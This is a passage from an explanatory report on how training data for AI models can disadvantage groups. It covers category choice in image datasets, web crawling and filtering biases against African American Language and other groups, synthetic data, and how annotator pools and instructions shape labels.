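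These samples had only 27 to 49 photographs per group. The classifiers might also disagree because some of them had never seen similar faces. To examine this, Khan and Fu split each dataset into thirds and trained a classifier on each third. For three of the four datasets, these classifiers agreed with one another more than classifiers trained on different whole datasets did, despite having much less data. This is decent evidence that the datasets' rules conflict, but it isn't decisive, because thirds of one dataset also share sources of photographs.

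### The categories of person in ImageNet

Other categories fail because a photograph can't show who belongs to them. The full version of ImageNet has more than 14 million images. Its builders took the categories from WordNet, a twentieth-century database of English nouns, then searched the web for pictures of each noun and asked online workers to confirm the matches. This gave ImageNet 2,832 categories of people, including slurs.

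In *Towards Fairer Datasets*, Yang, Qinami and colleagues (2019) screened these categories in two steps. First, 12 graduate students flagged every category that was offensive, or that was sensitive because it might offend if misapplied, such as "orphan" or "Zen Buddhist". The Art Newspaper (2019) reported 438 offensive and 1,155 sensitive categories. Online workers then rated how easily they could picture each remaining category, from 1 to 5, and Yang and colleagues recommended training only on those that averaged at least 4.

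| Categories of person | Number | Images |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe | 1,593 | 600,040 |
| Safe but hard to picture | 1,081 | 443,547 |
| Safe and easy to picture | 158 | 133,697 |
| All | 2,832 | 1,177,284 |

Only about one category in 18 passed both tests. The ImageNet team later announced on its website that it had removed 2,702 of the categories from the full dataset, which would leave 130, slightly fewer than the paper's 158.

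The second step matters because a category can collect images even when it isn't visible in them. A photograph often can't show whether someone is Bahamian, but a search engine will return people in traditional Bahamian costume, a worker who sees one will probably click "yes", and a model trained on the results will learn to recognize the costume.

High accuracy does not prove that a category is sound. Yang and colleagues trained a model on 143 of the safe categories, and it was right 89% of the time on "ancient", meaning a person who lived in ancient times. Many of those pictures showed artefacts with easily recognised colours and shapes, and some of these pictures had no person in them.

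Yang and colleagues point out weaknesses in their own repair. Workers gave "daughter" a perfect 5.0 for ease of picturing, presumably because many of them could think of one, although nothing in a photograph distinguishes a daughter from any other girl or woman. "Mother" also passed, but its pictures mainly show women holding children. Deleting categories removed the worst labels but did not change how pictures were collected for the rest.

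### Who assigns the categories

Most face datasets have relied on observers, and their documentation seldom explains how the observers decided. In *How We've Taught Algorithms to See Identity*, Scheuerman, Wade and colleagues (2020) examined the documentation of 92 image databases used for facial analysis. Of these, 34 gave no information about race or gender, 25 gave only summary figures, and 33 labelled each image. All 33 labelled gender, and 15 also labelled race. Nine of the 15 gave neither a source for their race categories nor a description of how anyone applied them, and the same was true of the gender categories in 29 of the 33.

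The categories varied a great deal. One database divided people into "Caucasian" and "Moroccan". Another had labels for "male" and "attractive woman", but none for other women or for attractive men. The makers of the MORPH database found 33 people whose records gave inconsistent races. They assigned some of them the race recorded on most of their images, looked at photographs of others until the team agreed, and labelled the rest "Other". This method looks arbitrary partly because MORPH's makers wrote it down, and databases with no description may have used worse ones.

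Some datasets still use labels assigned by observers. In *WIDER-FAIR*, Moussi, Ronval and colleagues (2026) present a dataset of 16,256 images for testing face detection. A single person labelled every face as Asian, Black, Indian or White, and as male or female, and the team openly calls these labels "perceived" ethnicity and sex. They chose ethnicity over skin tone because the lighting varied so much that Barack Obama appears with different skin tones in two pictures, and because European Union law refers to ethnic origin.

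Moussi and colleagues removed the whole image if the annotator was unsure about a face or if the face fitted none of the four groups, as with Native Americans. They did this to avoid forcing doubtful labels on people, but a model could therefore fail on everyone who is hard to classify without lowering its benchmark score. Andrews and colleagues had already warned that discarding images on which annotators disagree may exclude people who defy stereotypes, such as those of mixed ethnicity.

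To check the labels, Moussi and colleagues had a simple classifier predict them from numerical descriptions of the clearest faces, and its predictions usually matched. This suggests that the annotator was consistent, but not whether the people in the photographs would agree with the labels. Excluding the ambiguous faces also made the test easier.

The alternative is to ask the people themselves, as FHIBE did for most attributes. That is impossible for a collection like WIDER-FAIR, which reuses existing photographs of strangers at events such as parades and concerts. Asking is also not more accurate for every attribute. FHIBE's subjects reported how their skin tone appeared in each photograph, and Xiang and colleagues compared a sample of these reports with labels from their own experts. On a scale from 0 to 1, agreement on skin tone was 0.53 for one data vendor and 0.48 for another, compared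 with more than 0.8 for hair type. People know their own pronouns best, but they may be no better than anyone else at matching a photograph of their face to one of six colour samples.

Age raises the same problem. Andrews and colleagues report that in one dataset of web images, annotators could not place 40.2% of the people in any age group. They recommend recording each person's exact age when the photograph was taken, so that curators can later group the ages however they like.

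### What the model is to predict

The choice of target label can make a model unfair even if every group is well represented and every label is accurate. The best-known example is a commercial program that US health systems used to select patients for extra care, studied in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019). The program was meant to find the patients with the greatest health needs, but it predicted the cost of each patient's care.

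Cost is an imperfect stand-in for how sick patients are. Sick people need more care, but hospitals and insurers had spent about $1,800 a year less on Black patients than on white patients with the same number of chronic illnesses, partly because Black patients had less access to care. The program did not use race, and it predicted cost about equally well for both groups. But at the score that qualified patients for automatic enrolment, Black patients had 4.8 chronic conditions on average and white patients had 3.8, so Black patients had to be sicker to get the same help.

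Obermeyer and colleagues then trained models on the same patients with different target labels. Black patients made up 14.1% of the highest-risk group when the model predicted total cost, and 26.7% when it predicted the number of active chronic conditions. The researchers also worked with the program's manufacturer on a target that combined cost with health, which reduced their measure of bias by 84%. The number of chronic conditions is an imperfect measure too, since a patient with little access to doctors may have undiagnosed illnesses.

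The patients stayed the same and only the target changed, so this is unusually direct evidence that a design decision can cause unfairness. Adding more Black patients would not have fixed this, because their costs would also have understated their needs. An audit of the program's accuracy would probably have missed the problem, since the program accurately predicted costs, which were the wrong target.

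The age estimator could go wrong in a similar way. If the team uses strangers' guesses as its target, and these guesses are too high for one group, some under-18s in that group will be able to buy alcohol. The model will still appear to work well when it is evaluated against more guesses. Passport age is a better target because the law depends on it.

### Whether to classify people at all

Some critics object to sorting people into categories at all, because categories can leave some people out or entrench the divisions they describe. Khan and Fu note that the usual four racial categories have no place for the indigenous peoples of the Americas, and no clear place for the hundreds of millions of people in the Middle East and North Africa. They also cite Benthall and Haynes, who argue that racial categories have long served to stigmatise people, and that using them, even for fairness, risks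 making them seem natural and reproducing the inequality.

On the other side, Khan and Fu cite Hanna and colleagues, who argue that researchers can't ignore racial categories because people are affected by the race others believe them to be. A more practical argument is that without labels for skin tone and gender, Buolamwini and Gebru could not have shown that commercial programs failed far more often on dark-skinned women. Andrews and colleagues similarly write that staying unseen does not protect anyone from being "mis-seen".

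Keeping racial labels only to check whether a model works equally well for everyone is different from training a model to assign race to strangers. Most of the harm that critics fear from classifying individuals comes from the second use. Andrews and colleagues mention a study that drew criticism, even though its subjects had consented, because it trained a model to tell Uyghur, Korean and Tibetan faces apart, which could help the Chinese state watch Uyghurs. They say their own recommendations are not meant for evaluating systems that predict race or gender.

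The separation is hard to enforce once a dataset is public. As part of a critique, Khan and Fu trained four race classifiers on datasets that others had built or used to study fairness. Anyone else with the files could train similar classifiers for a worse purpose.

A flexible taxonomy is a more promising reply. Andrews and colleagues recommend letting people describe themselves, choose several categories, add an answer in their own words and change it later. They also recommend recording physical features such as skin colour and hair type. Where discrimination depends on what others see, a curator could also keep an observer's label, stored separately so that it never overwrites the person's own answer. A team could then test whether errors correlate with identity, perceived race or a physical feature such as skin tone. An observer's guess can still hurt or misrepresent the person, so collecting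 one needs a specific reason.

Each added attribute makes a person easier to identify and reveals more about them. Xiang and colleagues collected data on disability, pregnancy, height and weight but published only totals. This protects the subjects' privacy but prevents outside users from measuring whether a model does worse on disabled people. Yang and colleagues had online workers label the gender, skin colour and age of people in ImageNet images, then decided that releasing the labels would be unethical. Instead, they planned a web tool that would let users rebalance a category's images without seeing the labels.

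It also takes far more data. Xiang and colleagues divided FHIBE by the combination of age group, pronouns, ancestry subregion and skin tone, and got 1,234 groups with a median of nine images each. If a model has a true error rate of 14% on a group, as in the invented case, it has about a one in four chance of making no errors on nine independent images. FHIBE's images are not independent, because it has about six per main subject, so nine images may show only one or two people.

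A team can reduce this problem by recording fine categories and merging them only for a particular analysis. If the dataset includes 200 people with very dark skin, the team can report error for that group separately. If there are only nine, it may have to combine them with a neighbouring group, but it can say so and recruit more people. If the team had recorded only "dark", it would have to relabel every photograph before it could check whether error differed for people with very dark skin.

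## Collection and filtering: who gets into the data

Once a team has chosen its categories, it needs examples to put in them. The builders of very large datasets mostly copy material from the web and then filter it, using automatic rules or models to remove examples classed as harmful or low quality. A photograph or a page of text ends up in such a dataset only if somebody puts it online, a crawler (a program that follows links and copies the pages it finds) reaches it, and the filters leave it in. Each of these steps excludes a larger share of some groups' material than of others'.

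### Who puts material online

About a quarter of humanity, 2.2 billion people, was offline in 2025, according to *Year in review 2025* from ITU, the United Nations agency for telecommunications. These people appear in web data only if someone else photographs them or writes about them.

The effect is easy to see on Flickr, a photo-sharing site that supplied all the pictures in COCO, a widely used image dataset, and some of those in ImageNet. Naggita, LaChance and Xiang (2023), in *Flickr Africa*, searched the site for the names of African countries and analysed about 1.5 million pictures with a recorded location. They matched four of the countries with European ones of similar population:

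| African country | Pictures | European country | Pictures | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sierra Leone | 7,303 | Switzerland | 129,518 | 18 |
| Central African Republic | 2,954 | Finland | 119,901 | 41 |
| Lesotho | 5,121 | Slovenia | 86,630 | 17 |
| Djibouti | 5,179 | Cyprus | 77,826 | 15 |

Within Africa, countries with more internet users and a higher GDP tended to have more pictures. A country's official language made no measurable difference.

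Many of the African pictures also show the country as visitors see it. Naggita and colleagues took 2,000 pictures from each of the eight countries and checked where the photographers said they lived. Foreigners took 2.7 pictures of Sierra Leone for every one by a local, and 4.4 for every one in Djibouti. In the samples from Switzerland, Finland and Cyprus, locals took more pictures than foreigners did. The contrast is weaker in the full collection, where foreigners outnumber locals by 1.4 to 1 in Switzerland and 4.3 to 1 in Sierra Leone. The method also counts emigrants visiting family as foreigners.

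Paid annotators found similar kinds of scene in the pictures from both continents. Overall, 78% were outdoors and about 90% showed public places. The other 10% amounts to about 13,000 private scenes from Switzerland but only about 700 from Sierra Leone, which is very little for a model that has to recognise objects in people's kitchens. About 80% of the pictures carried Flickr's default licence, "All Rights Reserved", so a curator who respects licences can use only about a fifth of them.

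Searching by country name loses more of the relevant pictures. Of the pictures that came up for "Chad", 55% were from the United States and only 5% from Chad, presumably because Chad is also a man's name.

One curator whom Zhao and colleagues interviewed similarly struggled to find web images from African and Middle Eastern countries, but found plenty from India, Japan and the United States. A country with many images can still have few per person, though. Naggita and colleagues cite earlier work in which India was badly underrepresented in ImageNet relative to its population.

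### Which pages a crawler reaches

Text datasets usually start from Common Crawl, a non-profit organisation that publishes a snapshot of two to three billion web pages about once a month. Common Crawl reports that 64% of the 47 language models covered by the Mozilla Foundation's *Training Data for the Price of a Sandwich* used a filtered version of its data.

The snapshots cover only part of the web, and that part is not a representative sample. Paris, Çelikkanat and Foppiano (2026) explain in *Measuring What the Crawler Sees* that the crawler has a budget for each site and ranks sites by harmonic centrality, a measure of how easily one can reach a site by following links from the rest of the web. A site gets one point for every site that links to it directly, half a point for every site two links away, a third for every site three links away, and so on.

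A hypothetical national newspaper with direct links from 5,000 sites scores at least 5,000. If a blog in a small language has links from three sites, ten others link to those three, and the chain ends there, the blog scores 3 + 10/2 = 8, so the crawler will visit it rarely or never. The Mozilla Foundation concludes that this ranking makes the sites of digitally marginalised communities less likely to be included.

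Paris and colleagues, who work for Common Crawl, compared its snapshots from 2020 to 2025. In the model that best fits the data, about 40% of the domains the crawler draws on form a stable core, assumed to be in every snapshot, while the rest vary between snapshots. They did not examine who runs the core domains, so the claim about marginalised communities rests more on how the ranking works than on a measurement of who is missing. They also point out that no filter can recover a page that the crawler never fetched.

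Other material is missing for reasons unrelated to rank. Common Crawl does not copy pages that require a login, and according to *Selecting Language Models for Social Science* (2026), this excludes a lot of social media. Facebook and the *New York Times* block the crawler from most or all of their pages. People who mainly use radio and television leave less text. *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* (2026), a collection of articles from state media, has little or nothing from countries such as India where state media is mostly broadcast.

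The result is very uneven. In a snapshot from late 2025, English made up 42% of the content and Russian, the next language, 6.5%, according to *Toward Human-Centered AI-Assisted Terminology Work* (2025). In *FineWeb-CLaR*, Al Ghussin, Gavaller and colleagues (2026) looked at regions as well as languages, using web addresses to label 30.9 billion documents from FineWeb and FineWeb-2, two large text collections derived from Common Crawl. They counted 1.33 billion documents in British English and 546 in Malawian Chichewa, a language with millions of speakers.

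These counts are rough. Three quarters of the documents got no region label, because an address ending in ".com" often doesn't indicate one. That is presumably why British English came out ahead of American English. Even the highest-confidence labels matched the region declared on the page only 41% of the time. In a third of the language-region combinations, more than half the documents came from a single domain, so a count can also exaggerate how many people produced the text. Still, labelling errors are unlikely to explain a ratio of more than two million to one.

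Sampling can make small groups nearly disappear from a dataset. In an earlier version of their analysis, Al Ghussin and colleagues used about 2% of the English documents, and the Caribbean appeared to have almost no material. The gap closed when they used the full collection. A random sample of the web, taken to save computing, preserves each group's expected share but may contain too few documents from the smallest groups to be useful.

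### What curators can get elsewhere

A curator who can't find data about a group on the web can look for other sources, but these are often closed or expensive. Participants in the study by Zhao and colleagues said that medical records and private companies' data would help, but that they couldn't get them. One participant spent two years downloading files by hand because the source did not allow scraping. Another covered only Spanish and Arabic because they lacked training data in other languages.

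Naggita and colleagues recommend collecting pictures locally where internet use is low. They cite a project that gathered images from 264 households around the world and found that object recognition worked less well in poorer countries. Pictures of public places would have been unlikely to reveal this difference. Local collection also lets curators ask for consent. But a participant in Zhao and colleagues' study explained that a curator might first have to give people smartphones and hire staff in each region, so the groups hardest to find online also tend to cost the most to include.

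### How a filter changes a group's share

Most text filters are either word lists or trained classifiers. A word-list filter removes every text that contains a listed word, regardless of context. The builders of C4, a cleaned version of Common Crawl, used the Shutterstock list, which contains mainly sexual vocabulary. Another list, Hatebase, targets slurs, but its most frequent matches in one test included "slave" and "married to", so a filter using such a list can remove a history of abolition along with racist abuse.

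To make a classifier, developers collect examples of text to keep and text to remove. A model learns to tell them apart and scores each new text, and the developers delete texts that score below a threshold they choose. A classifier can take context into account, but its results depend on the examples. Toxicity classifiers often learn from comments that people have labelled as abusive. Quality classifiers learn to give higher scores to text that resembles a trusted source, such as Wikipedia or pages that Reddit users have linked to and upvoted. According to *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026), such quality filters tend to favour text from wealthy, educated and urban areas.

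Classifiers that identify a text's language also cause text to be lost, because they are unreliable for minority dialects and small languages. *propella-1* (2026) compared six European languages and found such different mixes of content that a single quality threshold could be too strict for some and too lenient for others. A filter can also favour the subjects on which developers test their models, as *Gaperon* (2025) reports of FineWeb-Edu, a collection of educational web pages.

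The arithmetic is simple. In an invented collection of 10,000 documents, 500 come from one group, a share of 5%. A filter removes 40% of the group's documents and 10% of everyone else's. That leaves 300 documents from the group and 8,550 others, so the group's share falls to 300/8,850, or 3.4%. In general, if *s* is the group's share before filtering, and the filter keeps a fraction $k_g$ of its documents and $k_o$ of the others, the new share is

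$$s' = \frac{s\,k_g}{s\,k_g + (1-s)\,k_o}$$

A second filter with the same removal rates would reduce the group's share to 2.3%. The first filter removed only 11.5% of the collection, so a developer who checks only the total would see nothing alarming. If that filter had removed 40% of the data from every group, the group's share would have stayed at 5%.

### African American Language in pretraining data

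Real filters have come close to these invented rates. Deas, Vente and colleagues (2025), in *Data Caricatures*, searched 12 collections of text used to train language models for African American Language (AAL), a variety of English that many Black Americans speak. It has its own grammatical rules, as in "He be driving" for something he does habitually. A classifier identified the documents in AAL:

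| Collection | Share of documents in AAL |
|---|---|
| RedPajama-v2 (little filtering) | 0.18% |
| Dolma | 0.12% |
| C4 before its word list | 0.11% |
| C4 | 0.07% |
| FineWeb | 0.03% |
| RedPajama | 0.007% |
| FineWeb-Edu (educational pages only) | 0.0009% |

The two versions of C4 are the easiest to compare because they differ only in the word list. The list removed 37% of AAL documents (from 447,032 to 280,604), compared with about 8% of all documents (from 395 million to 365 million). The other rows are harder to compare because the collections draw on different sources. The figure for RedPajama-v2 is also an estimate from a sample, with a margin of error of 0.09 percentage points.

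The classifier overcounts AAL because its developers built it for tweets. Three native speakers of AAL read about a thousand of the texts it had picked out of C4. They found features of AAL in only 45% of the texts to which it gave a probability between 50% and 60%, and in just 23% of those above 90%, because many of the high-scoring texts without such features were lists of search terms or rappers' names. Deas and colleagues call AAL underrepresented compared with the US population. That seems right, but the population share is a rough benchmark, since many Black Americans don't speak AAL and those who do may write mainstream English online.

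Many of the texts that did contain features of AAL were poor examples of it. The annotators thought that 51% of those in the filtered C4 were unlikely to be by a native speaker, and most of these didn't seem to have a human author. Some came from companies imitating AAL on social media. About 12% of the AAL documents in the filtered C4 shared phrases with hip hop lyrics, which are part of Black culture but don't show how people talk to a doctor or a bank. Adding more such texts would raise AAL's share of the data without teaching a model much about everyday speech.

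Deas and colleagues then tested 16 filters based on trained models, covering language, toxicity and quality. They compared the filters' average scores for 235,490 AAL documents from RedPajama-v2 and the same number in what they call White Mainstream English. Thirteen of the 16 filters favoured the mainstream texts. Curiously, two of the three exceptions were trained with Wikipedia as the example of good writing. One of Zhao and colleagues' participants had also complained that quality filters remove African American and Hispanic American vernacular.

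Average scores do not show how many documents each filter would delete, because that depends on the cut-off. The AAL documents were also about a third shorter and probably differed in subject, so dialect may not explain the whole gap. In a second test, 11 of the 16 filters were more likely to keep transcripts of ordinary AAL conversation than tweets or lyrics. Such transcripts are rare on the web, and Deas and colleagues suspect that the choice of sources matters more than the filters.

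### Filters and the people a text mentions

Filters can also remove text about a group, regardless of who wrote it. For *What Are They Filtering Out?*, Stranisci and Hardmeier (2025) read 55 technical reports on language models and sorted the methods for removing harmful text into eight types, from word lists to approved sources. They found that developers had become less open about how they filter. They then ran seven filters on samples from Common Crawl and identified the people mentioned by matching names to Wikidata, a public database. They use "post-colonial" for people from formerly colonised countries and minorities in the West such as African Americans. The table gives the percentage of mentions that each filter removed.

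| Filter | Western men | Post-colonial men | Western women | Post-colonial women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shutterstock word list | 2.3 | 1.6 | 4.2 | 3.0 |
| Hatebase word list | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| Perspective (toxicity) | 0.11 | 0.11 | 0.13 | 0.11 |
| FastText (toxicity) | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.7 |
| profanity-check (toxicity) | 0.21 | 0.22 | 0.89 | 0.52 |
| Quality, modelled on Wikipedia | 15.1 | 17.2 | 12.7 | 11.2 |
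| Quality, modelled on OpenWebText | 44.6 | 42.6 | 33.1 | 33.4 |

Stranisci and Hardmeier conclude that the word lists and toxicity classifiers make women even scarcer in the data. These filters lower women's share of mentions fairly consistently, but only slightly. Women accounted for 21.5% of mentions before filtering, and by the formula above the Shutterstock list lowers this to about 21.2%. The quality filter modelled on OpenWebText, a collection of pages linked from Reddit, raises it to 24.7% because it removes so many more mentions of men.

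The losses are larger for some kinds of people. Among Western women, the harm filters removed text about pornographic actors more than text about any other occupation, although this was not one of the five most common occupations in the data. The method covers only people famous enough to have a Wikidata entry, so it does not measure what happens to text about anyone else.

The choice of filter matters a great deal, because filters meant to catch the same harm flag different sentences. Profanity-check flagged only 36% of the sentences that the FastText classifier flagged. The quality filters did little to remove harmful text. The one modelled on Wikipedia removed 15% of all sentences but only about one in ten of those that the word lists or toxicity classifiers had flagged.

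### The audit of June 2026

Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues (2026), in *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models*, extended this work to more ways of mentioning people, such as words for gender identities and nationalities. They compared four filters with three guardrails, which are models that check what goes into and comes out of a chatbot once it is in use. These are the percentages of sentences that each system flagged, according to whether they mentioned transgender or cisgender (not transgender) people:

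| System | Transgender | Cisgender |
|---|---|---|
| Shutterstock word list | 76.8 | 48.5 |
| Hatebase word list | 3.5 | 5.7 |
| Dolma classifier | 20.5 | 23.0 |
| HateBERT classifier | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Llama-Guard (guardrail) | 38.1 | 21.5 |
| MD-Judge (guardrail) | 48.1 | 33.0 |
| Qwen3Guard (guardrail) | 68.3 | 43.6 |

The Shutterstock list also flagged 61.4% of the sentences that mentioned women, compared with 47.3% for men, and 99.3% of those that mentioned Central America. The last rate is so close to 100% that many of these sentences may well have come from a few similar pages. Stranisci and colleagues conclude that all the filters and guardrails over-flag marginalised groups. Their figures don't fully support this for transgender people, whom only one of the four filters flagged more often.

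The rates also come from a set of 72,659 sentences that at least one of the four filters had already flagged, so they are not the rates at which a filter would remove such sentences from the whole web. Suppose that 1,000 sentences mention transgender people, and the filters together flag 100 of them, 77 of which contain a word on the Shutterstock list. Another 1,000 mention cisgender people, and the filters flag 200 of them, 97 of which contain a word on the list. Within the flagged sentences, the list's rates are 77% and 48.5%, almost exactly as in the audit. But out of all the sentences, the list removes 7.7% of those about transgender people and 9.7% of those about cisgender people.

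Such a reversal seems unlikely, because earlier research found that lists of this kind remove harmless text about queer people. The audit alone can't rule it out, though.

Two linguistics students also read 500 sentences and decided which ones they would remove. They would have kept 88.5% of what the filters had flagged and 91.3% of what the guardrails had flagged. For example, the Dolma classifier had flagged a sentence about how doctors examine warts as toxic, but the students would have kept it. They found harmful sentences that all four filters had missed, such as an advertisement that treated sex workers as commodities.

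The 88.5% figure is not the filters' error rate, because Stranisci and colleagues deliberately included extra sentences on which the filters and guardrails disagreed, and these are likely to be harder cases than usual. The two students agreed on 85% of the sentences, and two people can't represent the range of views on what is harmful. They might also have judged a sentence differently if they had seen the whole page it came from.

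Image filters raise the same concern. Some developers use CLIP, a model that scores how well a picture matches its caption, to discard poor matches. *Who's in and who's out?* (2024) found that such a filter removed data linked to LGBTQ+ people, women and non-Western regions at higher rates. Groups already scarce in the raw data often lost the most. The filter also let through some sexually explicit pictures.

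### Why curators filter anyway

Common Crawl deliberately leaves hate speech in its snapshots because some researchers want to study it. A language model trained on such text may reproduce it, often harming the same groups whose text filters remove. C4's word list worked as its builders intended when it removed many African American Language (AAL) texts that the annotators thought inappropriate or stereotyped.

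Filtering can limit a model's harmful capabilities as well as make it politer. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) reports that removing selected text before training suppressed such capabilities in a model with 6.9 billion parameters, and that the effect withstood up to 10,000 steps of further training meant to undo it. Instructions given to a model after training are much easier to get around. But a filter for dangerous technical knowledge has a narrower target than a list of sexual words, so this result supports filtering without justifying every filter.

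Curators also have legal duties. Privacy laws restrict the use of personal data, and possessing sexual images of children is a crime in most countries, even if nobody notices them until after release. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) states that sexual content and sensitive personal data were removed from the model's training text, but it describes the filters only in general terms.

Filtering can make a model less capable and serve some of its users worse. Stranisci and colleagues cite research in which filtering for toxicity made a model's output safer but lowered its benchmark scores. A model trained on little abusive text also gets worse at recognising abuse. *A Framework for Auditing Chatbots for Dialect-Based Quality-of-Service Harms* (2025) warns that removing too much text by or about minorities can limit how well a model understands their dialects. The audits of filters make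 this plausible, but none of them trained models with and without a filter to measure how much worse the filtered model served the affected group.

Equal removal rates would not be a good goal either. If much of the text that mentions lesbians is pornography for men, keeping it would raise their share of the data without representing them. A more useful check is to read a sample of what the filter deleted, preferably with members of the group. In the invented case, the filter removed 200 of the group's 500 documents. If half of those are harmless and the team restores them, the group's share rises from 3.4% to about 4.5%. The remaining gap comes from documents the team has a reason to leave out.

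### Can synthetic data fill the gaps?

Curators who can't find real examples can generate them, as Karpukhin and colleagues did with faces. In one of the more encouraging results, *Improving Performance, Robustness, and Fairness of Radiographic AI Models* (2025) reports that models trained first on synthetic chest X-rays were more accurate overall and had gaps between groups that averaged 16% smaller. On one dataset, the gap fell from 0.051 to 0.038, but the confidence intervals overlap considerably (0.027 to 0.075 and 0.021 to 0.055), so the size of the improvement is uncertain. The synthetic images also helped every patient group, so the benefit may have come from having more data rather than from filling particular gaps in the data.

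The quality of text in under-resourced languages varies by language. *BhashaKritika* (2025) generated training text in Indian languages and discarded 3.4% of it using quality classifiers. The share discarded was far higher for Malayalam than for most of the languages, mainly because the generated text was repetitive. Synthetic text can be less biased than its sources. In textbook-style Hindi text, the religious bias score (where zero means no bias) was 1.14, down from 1.43 in the source documents. But the generated stories showed strong gender bias, with a score of 1.58.

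A generator is limited by what it has learned, usually from the same web that left the group out. It can still produce new combinations of things that are common in its training data, such as a familiar disease in a patient of an unusual age, so one of Zhao and colleagues' participants went a little too far in objecting that synthetic data still has the same underlying distribution. But a generator is much less likely to reproduce how people in Malawi write to each other if it was trained on hardly any examples. *Should I use Synthetic Data for That?* (2026) cites the risk of producing "caricatures" of minority groups, and *The Synthetic Mirror* (2025) warns that artificially balanced data can hide real inequalities.

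Synthetic faces have similar limits. According to *Toward Calibrated, Fair, and accurate Deepfake Detection* (2026), models trained only on synthetic faces are less accurate, and improvements in fairness may not carry over to real footage. According to *Synthetic Data Augmentation for Fairness under Data Imbalance* (2026), equal numbers of examples from each group are not always best either, and differences between synthetic and real data can add bias.

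The team with the age estimator could reasonably try adding synthetic faces of dark-skinned people aged about 20 to its training data, and keep them if the error on real faces falls. The team would still need real photographs of that group to measure the error. If the test faces also came from the generator, a good score might only mean that the model had learned how young people look in the generator's images.

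## Annotation: who labels, by what instructions, and how labels are combined

After filtering the examples, a curator recruits annotators, writes instructions, collects labels, measures how far the annotators agree and combines their answers into one label per example (aggregation). Any of these steps can disadvantage a group, even if the dataset has as many examples by or about that group as any other, because a model trained on the labels learns the annotators' judgements.

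### How the pool of annotators decides a label

Suppose that 90% of the people in group B and 30% of the people in group A find a certain comment offensive. A curator picks five annotators at random from a pool and goes with the majority. If 20% of the pool belongs to B, the chance that a random annotator finds the comment offensive is *p* = 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.3 = 0.42. The chance that at least three of the five do is

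$$\sum_{k=3}^{5} \binom{5}{k} p^k (1-p)^{5-k}$$

| Share of the pool from B | Chance that one annotator says "offensive" | Chance of an "offensive" majority |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 30% | 16% |
| 20% | 42% | 35% |
| 50% | 60% | 68% |
| 100% | 90% | 99% |

Hiring more annotators from the same pool doesn't help group B. With 25 annotators from the pool that is 20% B, the chance of an "offensive" majority falls from 35% to about 21%. Adding annotators makes an "offensive" majority more likely only if more than a third of the pool comes from B, because *p* exceeds one half only above that share.

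The curator could balance the pool, which raises the chance to 68%, or keep the pool and change the aggregation rule. For example, labelling a comment offensive if at least two of the five annotators object raises the chance to 70%. The two remedies treat other comments differently. If a comment offends 30% of each group, balancing the pool doesn't change its chance of an "offensive" label, but the two-vote rule raises that chance from 16% to 47%.

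The curator could also report the two groups' answers separately. But with five annotators from the original pool, about a third of the comments would have no annotator from B (0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33), so this rule needs a different pool too.

### Who gets recruited

*The Consensus Trap* (Munir, Mah and colleagues, 2026) reviews 346 papers on annotation from seven conferences between 2020 and 2025. It argues that curators usually treat annotators as interchangeable and choose them by speed, past accuracy and agreement with others. The reviewed papers give many examples of why the choice of annotators matters. People are more likely to flag hate speech when it targets their own racial group. When men rate how safe a street looks, they miss risks that women notice. Annotators from a region often flag an exaggerated depiction of it as harmful, while outsiders may call the same depiction representative.

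Platforms also limit who can annotate before a curator chooses anyone. Munir and colleagues cite an estimate that about 60% of potential contributors in emerging economies have only a smartphone, while most annotation tools need a desktop computer. *AfriHate* (2025), a collection of hate speech data in African languages, found no annotators for these languages on the usual platforms, so it recruited and trained native speakers, with one of them in charge of quality for each language.

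The review is better evidence that these problems exist than of how common they are. Munir and colleagues grouped findings by theme and did not estimate frequencies. Their search terms also included "epistemic justice" and "positionality", which probably brought in more critics of standard practice than a neutral sample would.

Most published datasets don't give enough detail to check whether the annotators suited the task. Kunilovskaya, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Who Annotates in NLP?*, used a language model to extract details of 2,667 annotation tasks from 1,603 papers on language processing. The papers described recruitment for 90.4% of the tasks, but the annotators' language proficiency for only 24.0% and their training for 18.7%. So a reader usually learns where a team found its annotators, and much less often whether they understood the language well. (A team may have checked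 and not mentioned it, as Kunilovskaya and colleagues point out.)

### What annotators are told

The best-known study of annotators and dialect is *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection* (Sap, Card and colleagues, 2019). It examined two widely used collections of tweets labelled by crowdworkers, one of about 25,000 tweets and one of about 100,000. An automatic classifier estimated the probability that each tweet was in African American Language (AAL), which the paper calls African American English. This probability had a correlation of 0.42 with the label "offensive" in the smaller collection and 0.35 with "abusive" in the larger one.

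Sap and colleagues then trained a model on each collection and counted false positives, meaning tweets the model classified as offensive or abusive but the annotators had not.

| Training data | Label | False positives, AAL | False positives, white-aligned English |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smaller collection | Offensive | 46.3% | 9.0% |
| Larger collection | Abusive | 26.0% | 4.5% |

The models made the opposite mistake, missing tweets that annotators had flagged, more often on white-aligned tweets. Of the tweets that annotators had marked as hateful, abusive or spam, the model trained on the larger collection assigned none of these labels to 30.5% of the white-aligned tweets and 4.2% of the AAL tweets. In a separate set of tweets by people who had reported their race, African American authors' tweets were 1.5 times as likely as white authors' to be labeled "offensive".

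These correlations don't prove that the annotators were at fault. The builders of the smaller collection found their tweets by searching for terms from the Hatebase list of slurs, and that search may have brought in AAL tweets with unusually strong language. Sap and colleagues also had to assume that tweets are, on average, equally toxic across dialects.

Their experiment is stronger evidence, because it changed only the instructions. Different crowdworkers labelled the same 1,351 tweets under three conditions, with five labels per tweet in each. One group saw only the tweet, another also saw its likely dialect, and a third was told to consider the author's likely race. When workers were asked whether an AAL tweet could offend anyone, 42.5% of answers were "yes" in the ordinary condition, compared with 33.1% when workers saw the dialect and 30.1% when they were told to consider race. With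 "no" scored as 0, "maybe" as 0.5 and "yes" as 1, the average fell from 0.55 in the ordinary condition to 0.44 in each of the other two.

The wording of the question mattered even more. When Sap and colleagues asked whether a tweet was offensive "to you", the average in the ordinary condition was only 0.33. Thinking about race lowered it to 0.25, but seeing the dialect made no statistically significant difference. So two curators with the same tweets and workers could get quite different datasets by wording one question differently.

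About 75% of the workers described themselves as white, and some may have changed their answers to avoid seeming prejudiced. The experiment also didn't compare Black and white annotators, so it is more direct evidence for improving the instructions than for changing who annotates.

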